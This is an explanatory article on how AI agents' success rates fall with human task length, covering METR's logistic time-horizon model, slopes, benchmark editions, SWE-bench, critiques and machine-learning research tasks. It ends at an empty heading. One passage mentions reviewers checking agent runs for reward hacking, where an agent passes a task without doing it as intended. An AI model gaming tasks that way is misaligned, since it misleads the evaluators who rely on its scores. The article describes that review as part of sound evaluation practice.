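# How AI Agents' Success Falls with Task Length in Different Domains

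## How to read a curve of success against task length

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, reading files or clicking on web pages. A program called the scaffold gives it tools and returns the result of each step. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. On most benchmarks, agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. Success falls steeply with task length in some kinds of work, gradually in others and hardly at all in a few. Comparing these declines across domains, such as programming and mathematics, requires a common scale.

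Task length is usually measured in human time, which is how long a suitably skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent showing its probability of success against human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to mathematical puzzles, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extends it to published scores from science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and video.

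### Human time

Task length is measured by how long the task takes people, not the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. Kwa and colleagues exclude failed human attempts and, when several people have completed a task, take the geometric mean of their times, so two and eight hours count as four hours rather than five.

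An agent's time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. The people METR hires know the field but not the particular project, and METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A maintainer who already knew the code would finish sooner, so timing maintainers instead would give the same agent a shorter horizon.

A task also counts as long only if it can't be split into independent shorter tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because each repair exposes the next fault.

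### The formula

For one agent on one set of tasks, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the human time of the task. The numbers h and β describe the agent, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The first of the two, h, is the 50% horizon: when t equals h the difference of logarithms is zero, exp(0) is one, and p comes out at one half. The other, β, is the slope. Its meaning is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the formula rearranges to

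ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Each time t doubles, log₂ t rises by one and the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls by β. If β is 0.6, each doubling divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes the right-hand side as α − β log₂ t, which is the same line with α in place of β log₂ h.

The slope is constant in log odds but not in percentage points, so the same slope produces a smaller drop near the top of the scale than in the middle. At β = 0.6, doubling a task's length lowers a 50% success rate to about 35%, but a 95% success rate only to about 91%.

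Length goes on a logarithmic scale partly because task lengths vary so widely. The tasks of Kwa and colleagues run from one second to about 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings, and on a linear axis everything under an hour would crowd against the left edge. The scale also reflects the assumption that equal ratios of length are equal steps in difficulty, since ten extra minutes turn a five-minute task into a different job but hardly change an eight-hour one. The formula uses only the ratio of h to t, so both can be measured in minutes or hours without changing the result.

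The S-shaped logistic curve comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many human exams. In this theory, the probability of a right answer depends on the gap between a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty, and statisticians infer both from the answers. Kwa and colleagues replace the inferred difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task. This works only where human time predicts how difficult a task is for agents. Researchers also dispute whether the logistic is the right shape in every domain.

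Researchers find h and β by running the agent several times on each task, scoring each run as a pass or a fail, and computing the values that make the observed results most probable. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that sixteen variants of one exercise together count as four tasks and cannot dominate the fit.

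The curve shows success averaged over tasks. A 50% success rate at one hour could mean that the agent always solves half of the one-hour tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each one half the time. METR places the agents it tested somewhere in between. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ a good deal in difficulty for an agent. The more they differ, the flatter the average curve, even if success on each task depends sharply on its difficulty.

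### Three agents with the same horizon

The slope β and the horizon h are independent. Increasing h shifts the whole curve to the right, while increasing β makes it steeper without moving its midpoint. The table shows three invented agents, each with h = 60 minutes, and the remaining values are calculated from the formula.

| Slope β | Growth in odds of failure per doubling | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | 80% horizon |
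|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 62% | 50% | 38% | 1.3 minutes |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 77% | 50% | 23% | 12 minutes |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 92% | 50% | 8% | 27 minutes |

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 80%. An 80% success rate is odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386/β doublings shorter than h. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.386/β) times the 80% horizon, which is about 47 times for the agent with the shallow curve, 5 times for the middle one and 2.2 times for the steep one. A chart of 50% horizons would place all three agents at the same height, even though their success rates on quarter-hour tasks would be very different.

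The ranking of two agents can reverse between the 50% and 80% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.25 has an 80% horizon of about 2.6 minutes, a tenth of the steep one-hour agent's.

Further from the midpoint, the calculated horizons are extrapolations. The three agents' calculated 99% horizons are about a hundredth of a second, 18 seconds and 4 minutes, and no benchmark has tasks that take a person a hundredth of a second. METR declines to report a 99% horizon for its own agents. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

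Some published fits, such as Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, also constrain all agents to the same slope. Such a fit can estimate horizons well, but it can't show whether one agent's curve is steeper than another's.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test an agent that knows nothing still scores something, and the plain formula, which falls to zero for very long tasks, cannot be right. METR's comparison of domains adds a term c for the chance of guessing correctly:

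p = c + (1 − c) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

METR sets c to zero for questions with free-form answers and to 1/n for questions with n options. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it uses 1/1000.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, the curve levels off at 25% instead of zero, and success at the horizon h is 62.5% rather than 50%. The horizon is then the length at which the agent would get half the questions right without guessing. Using the length at which raw scores cross 50% would overstate the horizon by a factor of about 2.2 if the slope is 0.6.

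Ignoring the correction for guessing also makes curves look flatter than they are. If an agent can answer 80% of the short questions and 20% of the long ones without guessing, then guessing the rest on a four-option test will raise its scores to 85% and 40%. A line through those raw scores has a slope nearly a quarter too low. A comparison between a multiple-choice exam and a programming benchmark would then show a difference in slope that comes from guessing on the exam.

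### Notation, and growth over time

Papers define the slope parameter differently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) writes the curve as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), but calls the exponent β instead of b. The curve is the same as in the formula above, but b is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of length, while the β above is the slope per doubling of length. A doubling adds 0.693 to the natural logarithm, so b = β/0.693, and the three agents have b of about 0.36, 0.87 and 1.73.

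The two conventions are easy to confuse because METR's own documents use the letter β for both. METR equates a β of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold rise in the odds of failure per doubling, which is the convention of doublings. But its note on modelling assumptions gives the 80% horizon as h(1/4)^(1/β), which holds only for natural logarithms. A formula printed with a bare "log" doesn't show which convention it uses, and checking the expression for the 80% horizon is often the quickest way to find out. For a one-hour agent, mistaking a b of 0.6 for a β of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes instead of the correct 6.

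The curve describes one agent at one date, so its steepness does not measure the rate of progress. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. To measure growth, Kwa and colleagues run a second regression, of the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date, and use it to calculate the doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles. They use the letter β for the coefficient in this regression too. A domain with a steep curve may have a horizon that doubles every few months, or one that has not changed for years.

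If new models gain 0.6 in log odds on tasks of every length, the horizon grows about fivefold where β is 0.25 but only 1.4-fold where β is 1.2. Equal gains would therefore lengthen horizons faster in the domain with the shallower curve. But a single curve doesn't show how large the gains will be or whether they will be equal across domains, so its slope alone can't predict how fast the horizon will grow.

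### What a comparison of domains needs

The human times have to be comparable across domains. If the people timed in one domain work half as fast as those in another, every task in that domain looks twice as long, which doubles the horizon but leaves the slope, β, unchanged. But random error in the times flattens the curve, because it mixes easy tasks in with the long ones and hard tasks in with the short ones. METR expects this noise to lower 80% horizons and, for the most capable agents, to raise 50% horizons.

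Error in estimated task length also distorts the slope if it grows with length. If tasks truly span six doublings in length but raters' estimates span eight, a slope of 0.6 shrinks to 0.45. Analysts sometimes lengthen a task's human time to allow for the people who failed at it, as METR does for some benchmarks. If people fail more often at longer tasks, this also stretches the range of lengths. There are good reasons for the adjustment, but slopes computed with and without it measure slightly different things.

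The tasks must also cover a wide range of lengths. For example, an agent might attempt fifty half-hour tasks and fifty one-hour tasks once each, with a horizon between the two lengths. Its success rate would drop by about 6 percentage points between the two groups if the slope were 0.25, and by about 15 if it were 0.6. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, which is too large to tell the two slopes apart. If the groups were six doublings apart, the expected drops would be about 36 and 72 points, and a hundred attempts would usually be enough to distinguish the slopes.

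Many benchmarks publish only one percentage per agent, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. For example, on a test made up half of 15-minute tasks and half of four-hour tasks, all three agents from the table would score exactly 50%. Telling them apart requires scores for each task, or at least for benchmark splits such as easy, medium and hard. Two splits are enough to calculate the slope by hand. If an agent scores 77% at 15 minutes and 23% at four hours, its log odds are about +1.2 and −1.2, a fall of 2.4 over four doublings of task length, or 0.6 per doubling. Where only an overall score exists, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, taken from its own software tasks, which gives a rough horizon but no evidence about the slope.

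Finally, the slope is reliable only if the agent succeeds at more than a few tasks and fails at more than a few. Suppose it fails one of fifty short tasks and two of fifty long ones. The fitted curve shows success falling with length, but one more failure among the short tasks, perhaps from a faulty answer key, would make it flat. The same problem arises when an agent fails almost every task, because the slope then depends on a few successes. On a saturated benchmark, where the best models rarely fail, researchers can still fit a curve to weaker models, but the slope describes only those models.

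## Software engineering tasks timed with human experts

Software engineering has the most thoroughly measured curve of any domain, because METR timed people it hired to attempt the same tasks as the agents. METR also uses the slope of this curve, 0.6, for benchmarks with only one published score, where it has to assume a slope. That slope describes a particular collection of tasks, which METR has expanded twice since 2025.

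### The tasks and the timed attempts

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites that cover very different lengths.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software problems |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

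One very short task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, making it run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. According to Kwa and colleagues, the shortest tasks that could stand alone as commercial projects take around one hour.

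The people METR timed made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR calculates human time from successful attempts alone, so it leaves out nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the time instead of measuring it.

Task length means something different for RE-Bench than for the other task sets. Its seven tasks are open-ended, and a person can keep improving their score, so METR assigns each a length of eight hours. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Many of those people must have scored below that average, whereas HCAST task lengths count only the times of people who reached the target score.

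Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR now runs each agent six times. It first tries the agent on a separate, smaller set of tasks to choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures. After the main runs, reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task without doing it as intended, and correct the scores where necessary. METR then fits the agent's curve, weighted by task family.

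To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues repeat the calculation 10,000 times on resampled data, drawing first task families, then tasks, then individual runs. The resulting intervals are wide, but the errors are similar across agents. For example, if the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy, every agent's horizon is overestimated. The growth of the horizon over time is therefore better established than any single agent's horizon.

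### A slope of about 0.6

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon determines the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that their models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. By the logistic formula, a ratio of four gives a slope of 0.69, a ratio of five gives 0.60 and a ratio of six gives 0.54. The reference slope of 0.6 is in the middle of this range.

The slope also seems to have changed little as models improved. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days over that period, while the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. At those rates, the gap between the two horizons would have narrowed by less than a fifth of a doubling in six years, whereas it would have widened if the curves had been getting steadily flatter.

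Individual slopes for four later measurements can be calculated from METR's published horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 and gives the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4. METR lists that model's 50% horizon, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both values for Claude Opus 4.5. All four measurements use TH1.0, the original edition of the task suite. The last two columns are calculated from the horizons.

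| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 0.41 |

The first three slopes are close to the reference value, but the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is much flatter. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. If it had the same 80% horizon but a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would have been about 2 hours 14 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5's.

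This could mean that newer models fail in a different pattern, but the data are too limited to establish it. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the 80% horizon stays at 27 minutes, the ends of that interval correspond to slopes of 0.68 and 0.25. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few unexpected successes on long tasks could have flattened the curve. The Decoder reports that METR attributed the interval's high upper end to limited data.

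The slope also reflects how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If an agent always succeeded or always failed at any given task, a slope of 0.6 would require tasks of the same length to vary widely in difficulty. A quarter of one-hour tasks would have to be as hard for the agent as a typical task of more than three and a half hours, and another quarter as easy as a typical 17-minute task. The real spread is smaller, because some of GPT-5's failures were due to chance. But much of it comes from the tasks rather than from any one agent, since models tend to succeed at the same ones. Kwa and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.73 between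 the successes of different models.

The slope of 0.6 also doesn't correspond to a single way of failing. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. Giving up too early was o1's most common fault, accounting for 16 of its failures and eight of GPT-4's. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 failed at harder tasks. Still, the kinds of failure changed considerably while the ratio of the horizons stayed between about four and six.

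### Within the suites and across them

The slope of 0.6 comes from fitting one curve to all three suites together, and it doesn't hold equally well within each one. RE-Bench alone can't give a slope because all its tasks have the same length. SWAA tasks span about five doublings in length, but they are too easy to reveal a slope for recent agents. By the formula, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should fail a ten-second task about once in 300 attempts. Only much weaker models fail SWAA tasks often enough to show a slope.

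Kwa and colleagues describe the logistic fit as fairly good but note a sudden drop in success rates from SWAA to HCAST, which is larger than the difference in task length would explain. The suites also differ in kind. A SWAA task is a single step, and some can be answered by guessing, while an HCAST task may require an agent to explore files and run programs. For a model with a horizon of around a minute, the drop falls in the middle of the curve and is fitted as an effect of length, which makes the curve steeper than success within either suite would suggest. For a model with a horizon of several hours, the drop is far from the midpoint and has much less effect.

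HCAST is the only suite that could show a slope across the lengths of most interest, because its tasks span nearly 11 doublings in length. Even there, the decline is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve, and found it nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The reference slope averages over pooled tasks that take from seconds to more than a day, so the actual drop in success between two particular lengths, such as 5 and 20 minutes, can differ from what the slope predicts.

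Leaving out SWAA does not overturn METR's result on growth. When Kwa and colleagues removed it, the trend for 2023 to 2025 still agreed with the longer trend since 2019. This check did not test the slope.

The pool also includes cybersecurity tasks, which METR hired security professionals to do. They had less experience on average than the software engineers, which may make the security tasks look longer relative to the software tasks. A single curve for all the tasks doesn't give a separate horizon or slope for security work.

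### TH1.1 and the shortage of long tasks

By the end of 2025, the best agents succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR needed more long ones. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and revised the definitions or human times of 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software for testing agents, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute.

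Changing the software had a small effect, and changing the tasks had a larger one. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 minutes with Inspect.

| Model | TH1.0 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | TH1.1 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
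| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

From TH1.0 to TH1.1, the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. GPT-4's and GPT-5's horizons were about four doublings apart in TH1.0 and are nearly six apart in TH1.1. The models had not changed, so the same difference in ability now spans a wider range of task lengths. This would tend to flatten the curves, since each doubling of length adds less difficulty. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

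The estimated doubling time also fell, from 165 days in TH1.0 to 131 in TH1.1 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR's intervals for the two editions overlap, so the faster growth may result from the choice of tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to its note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

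TH1.1 narrowed the intervals, but METR had still measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. Errors in those estimates would distort the curve at the lengths where the newest agents begin to fail, and running the agents more times cannot correct them.

Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The agent solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. Having so few failures also makes the slope uncertain. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned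 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Longer tasks in TH2

METR's next edition, TH2, accompanied its report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. It also includes tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding.

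*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, between the 131 days that METR found in TH1.1 for models since 2023 and the 89 days for those since 2024. The trend therefore shows no obvious break at these longer tasks.

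The reported horizon is also roughly consistent with the earlier data. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 46 hours, close to a 40-hour week. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the starting value is very uncertain.

A week-long horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time do not determine the slope. If the slope is still 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of about eight hours. If it is 0.41, as calculated for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is under four hours. The difference matters to anyone who expects an agent to complete a day's work 80% of the time.

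Longer tasks are also harder to time with human experts. Ten attempts at a one-hour task take about ten hours of work, but ten attempts at a 40-hour task take about 400. Some attempts will fail, which leaves even fewer usable times. As tasks get longer, the curve will probably depend more on estimated times, and therefore on how well the estimators judge unfamiliar work.

### SWE-bench Verified and whose time counts

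All the human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates, so it tests how using estimates affects the results. The benchmark consists of real problems from open-source projects such as Django, a framework for building websites, and Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Its creators kept only well-specified problems with solutions that a computer can check. Each estimate is for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

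When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to this benchmark, the horizon again grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the time estimates may partly explain the faster growth. An engineer who knows the code might fix a simple fault in a few minutes, while a newcomer must first find the right file. On a hard problem, finding the file is a smaller share of the work. The estimates may therefore understate a contractor's time most, proportionally, on the easiest problems.

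Such an error would stretch the time scale, because easy problems would look much shorter than they are for a contractor and hard problems only a little shorter. As a model improved, the length of the problems it could solve would then appear to double more times. Success would also appear to fall more slowly with length. If stretching explained the entire difference in growth, one doubling of contractor time would correspond to about two doublings of estimated time, and a slope of 0.6 would shrink to 0.3. The effect on the slope would be smaller if models have also improved faster on this kind of repair than on METR's tasks, which is possible. A flatter curve on SWE-bench Verified would not by itself show that its long problems are unusually easy for agents.

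In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's internal software projects and compared their times with those of the maintainers, who already knew the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would therefore be only about 7 to 24 minutes if based on the maintainers' times. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

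The slope could also change, because the ratio varied from 5 to 18, a difference of nearly two doublings. If the larger ratios applied mainly to short issues, the curve would be flatter on the maintainers' scale, and if they applied mainly to long issues, it would be steeper. Comparisons of slopes across domains therefore need to consider how familiar the timed people were with the work as well as how skilled they were.

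### Realistic tasks and representative people

Critics say METR's tasks are artificial and rely on too few people. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty.

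To test whether such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel and whether its environment changed during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model in the study exceeded 30% success on the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a drop from 50% to 30% success is equivalent to dividing the horizon by about 2.7.

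The 30% figure is a raw success rate for models from 2025 and earlier, so it does not separate the effect of messiness from that of length or describe current agents. Kwa and colleagues also found that success improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no plateau on the messier half. That result supports using the trend more than it supports applying the horizon itself to ordinary jobs. METR makes the same distinction and describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy and rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would allow AI to automate all jobs.

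Messiness could also affect the slope. If longer tasks tend to be messier, part of the decline in success comes from messiness, and the curve is steeper than length alone would make it. Length and messiness may be more strongly correlated in real projects than in METR's tasks, since a project lasting weeks usually involves other people and changing goals. The slope of 0.6 applies to self-contained tasks and could easily be different for messier work.

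Witkin's second objection is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Most came from universities ranked in the world's top 100, and they had about five years' experience on average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to measure how uncertainty in their times affects doubling times. It accounts for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no one had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

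The horizons were less stable. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between people could more than double or more than halve a horizon. These results support Witkin's objection to reading the horizon as an exact number of hours, but they change METR's estimate of growth very little.

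Counting failed attempts would probably also flatten the curve, since people failed far more often on the longer suites than on SWAA. ErnestScribbler identifies another possible bias: more skilled people may have done the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, making the tasks look shorter. The range of lengths would then be too narrow and the measured slope too steep. Testing this would require more data from METR.

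## Machine-learning research tasks

Much of machine-learning research has no clear end point, unlike most software tasks, which are finished when the program works. Someone trying to make a model train faster might gain 2% in an afternoon and 10% in a month, and could still find further gains. More time usually gives a better result, so the length of the task depends on how good the result has to be. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as success before they can plot it against task length, and their choice affects both the horizon and the slope.

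### From grades to passes

In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) compares people and agents by their return curves, which show how the score on one task changes with the time or money spent on it.

Threshold scoring turns such a score into a pass or a fail. Researchers choose a pass mark, find out how long a person needs to reach it, and check whether an agent reaches it on a fixed budget. METR cites the Claude Opus 5 system card as an example. The card compares the model's scores on several AI research tasks with those a person achieved after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. RE-Bench's eight-hour pass mark works the same way.

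A pass mark discards information, since an agent that just misses it counts the same as one that made no progress. METR's alternative, the continuous time horizon, is the time a person would need to match the agent's score. If an agent speeds up a program by 6%, and people take 20 hours to do that, its horizon on the task is 20 hours. METR considers this measure much more statistically efficient, so it takes fewer runs to tell two agents apart. But it requires data on how people's scores rise with time spent, not just how long they take to reach the pass mark, and it works badly where those scores rise in sudden steps.

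Several pass marks on one task do produce a curve of success against human time. Suppose that people gain g points each time they double their time, and that an agent's scores on repeated runs follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with scale s. The chance that a run at least equals the score people reach in time t is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g/s) (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the human time needed to equal the agent's median score. This is the curve for software tasks with β = g/s. If people gain 6 points per doubling and the agent's scale is 10 points, the slope is 0.6. If the agent becomes twice as consistent, the slope doubles to 1.2, even though its typical score has not changed.

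A slope from a single research task depends on how fast people improve and how much the agent's results vary. On METR's software tasks, much of the slope comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so a slope of 0.6 could have quite different causes in the two cases.

### Why crossing return curves are not a slope

RE-Bench, from 2024, compared people and agents on the same research-engineering tasks at several time budgets. Agents did better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. In another July note, METR (2026) reports the same pattern in PaperBench (2025), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published machine-learning papers. The models in both comparisons are now old, but METR still considered the pattern a good description of agents in mid-2026.

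People can overtake the agents even while the agents' scores are rising, as long as those scores rise more slowly than people's, so the crossing doesn't show that success falls with task length. The two kinds of curve also measure different things, since a return curve shows scores on the same task as the budget changes, while a success-versus-length curve compares different tasks.

The next table shows a hypothetical task on which an agent starts well and then improves little. The last column is based on the assumption that people gain 10 points each time they double the time they spend.

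| Budget | Person's score | Agent's score | Human time to equal the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 25 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 20 | 28 | 7.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 30 | 30 | 8.0 hours |
| 16 hours | 40 | 31 | 8.6 hours |

The curves cross at eight hours. The agent's horizon on this task also depends on its time budget, and it equals the crossing point only when that budget is exactly eight hours. The table doesn't determine the slope β, because average scores don't show how much the agent's results vary between runs. Two agents with these averages could have slopes of 0.3 and 3.

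METR explains the crossing with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found those, spending more on it adds little, while a person continues to find others. An agent that achieves more than a person with $1,000 would therefore not double its gain if it were run twice. The model predicts that an agent will do worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, but that earlier human work will not change how agents compare with people. On this account, an agent falls behind because it runs out of ideas it can find, not because it loses its way in a long task.

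Return curves also depend on how researchers collect the scores. A person who expects to work for a week will plan differently than they would with a one-day deadline, so their score at the end of the first day may be lower. METR notes that scores taken partway through a long run are comparable with scores from separate shorter runs only if expectations about the future don't affect the work.

### WeirdML and estimated human times

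The 2026 post *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to graded machine-learning tasks. WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual problems for language models. In one, a model receives 512 points on a plane, some forming a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star and the rest noise. The model must write a program that learns from 1,000 examples to recognise the shape and runs within two minutes on one graphics processor.

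Each task in the post had five pass marks, at scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The budget did not cover timing people, so four language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4) estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach each mark. They received the task description, the rules for the imagined researcher, and examples of programs that had achieved various scores.

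The models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing them, the author made estimates for three of the tasks, which were about a third of the models' at the 25% mark and an eighth at the 95% mark. The author suspects that the models' estimates didn't account for shortcuts available to a person with weeks to work, such as labelling data by hand.

With the models' time estimates, the 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, about four times METR's TH1.1 figure, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about three times METR's. When the author rescaled the times to match the human guesses, the horizons fell by a factor of three to eight, which brought them close to METR's. The author thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changed much less, rising to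 5.7 months.

The author fitted a logistic curve for each model, but the table of results lists only horizons, not slopes. There are also reasons to distrust the slopes. The fit requires success to fall with length, so it could not have found a flat or rising curve. It also pairs each result with all four time estimates as if they were separate observations. The author points out that this smears the data along the time axis and probably biases the slope. Smearing of this kind makes a curve flatter.

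Pooling the pass marks has the opposite effect. The author fitted separate curves for GPT-5 and found shorter horizons at the 90% and 95% marks than at the 25% and 50% marks. So among tasks with the same estimated human time, GPT-5 did worse on those with a higher pass mark. The author's explanation is that reaching a high score may take one clever idea and little code, while reaching a modest score on another task may take hours of routine programming, which language models do very quickly. High marks also tend to take people longer, so the long end of the pooled curve contains more of the tasks that are hard for their length, which makes it steeper than the curves for the separate marks.

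The human guesses would steepen the curve further because they reduce the longest times more than the shortest. This narrows the gap between the 25% and 95% marks by about 1.4 doublings. If the models' estimates for a task spanned four doublings, the corrected range would be 2.6 doublings and the slope would be about 50% steeper.

The author says the study's main weakness is that no one knows how long people actually take on these tasks, and puts little weight on the absolute horizons and more on their growth. That is reasonable, because an error that multiplies every time estimate by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the guesses for the three tasks suggest that the error grows with task length, which makes the growth rate less certain.

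### The expenditure horizon

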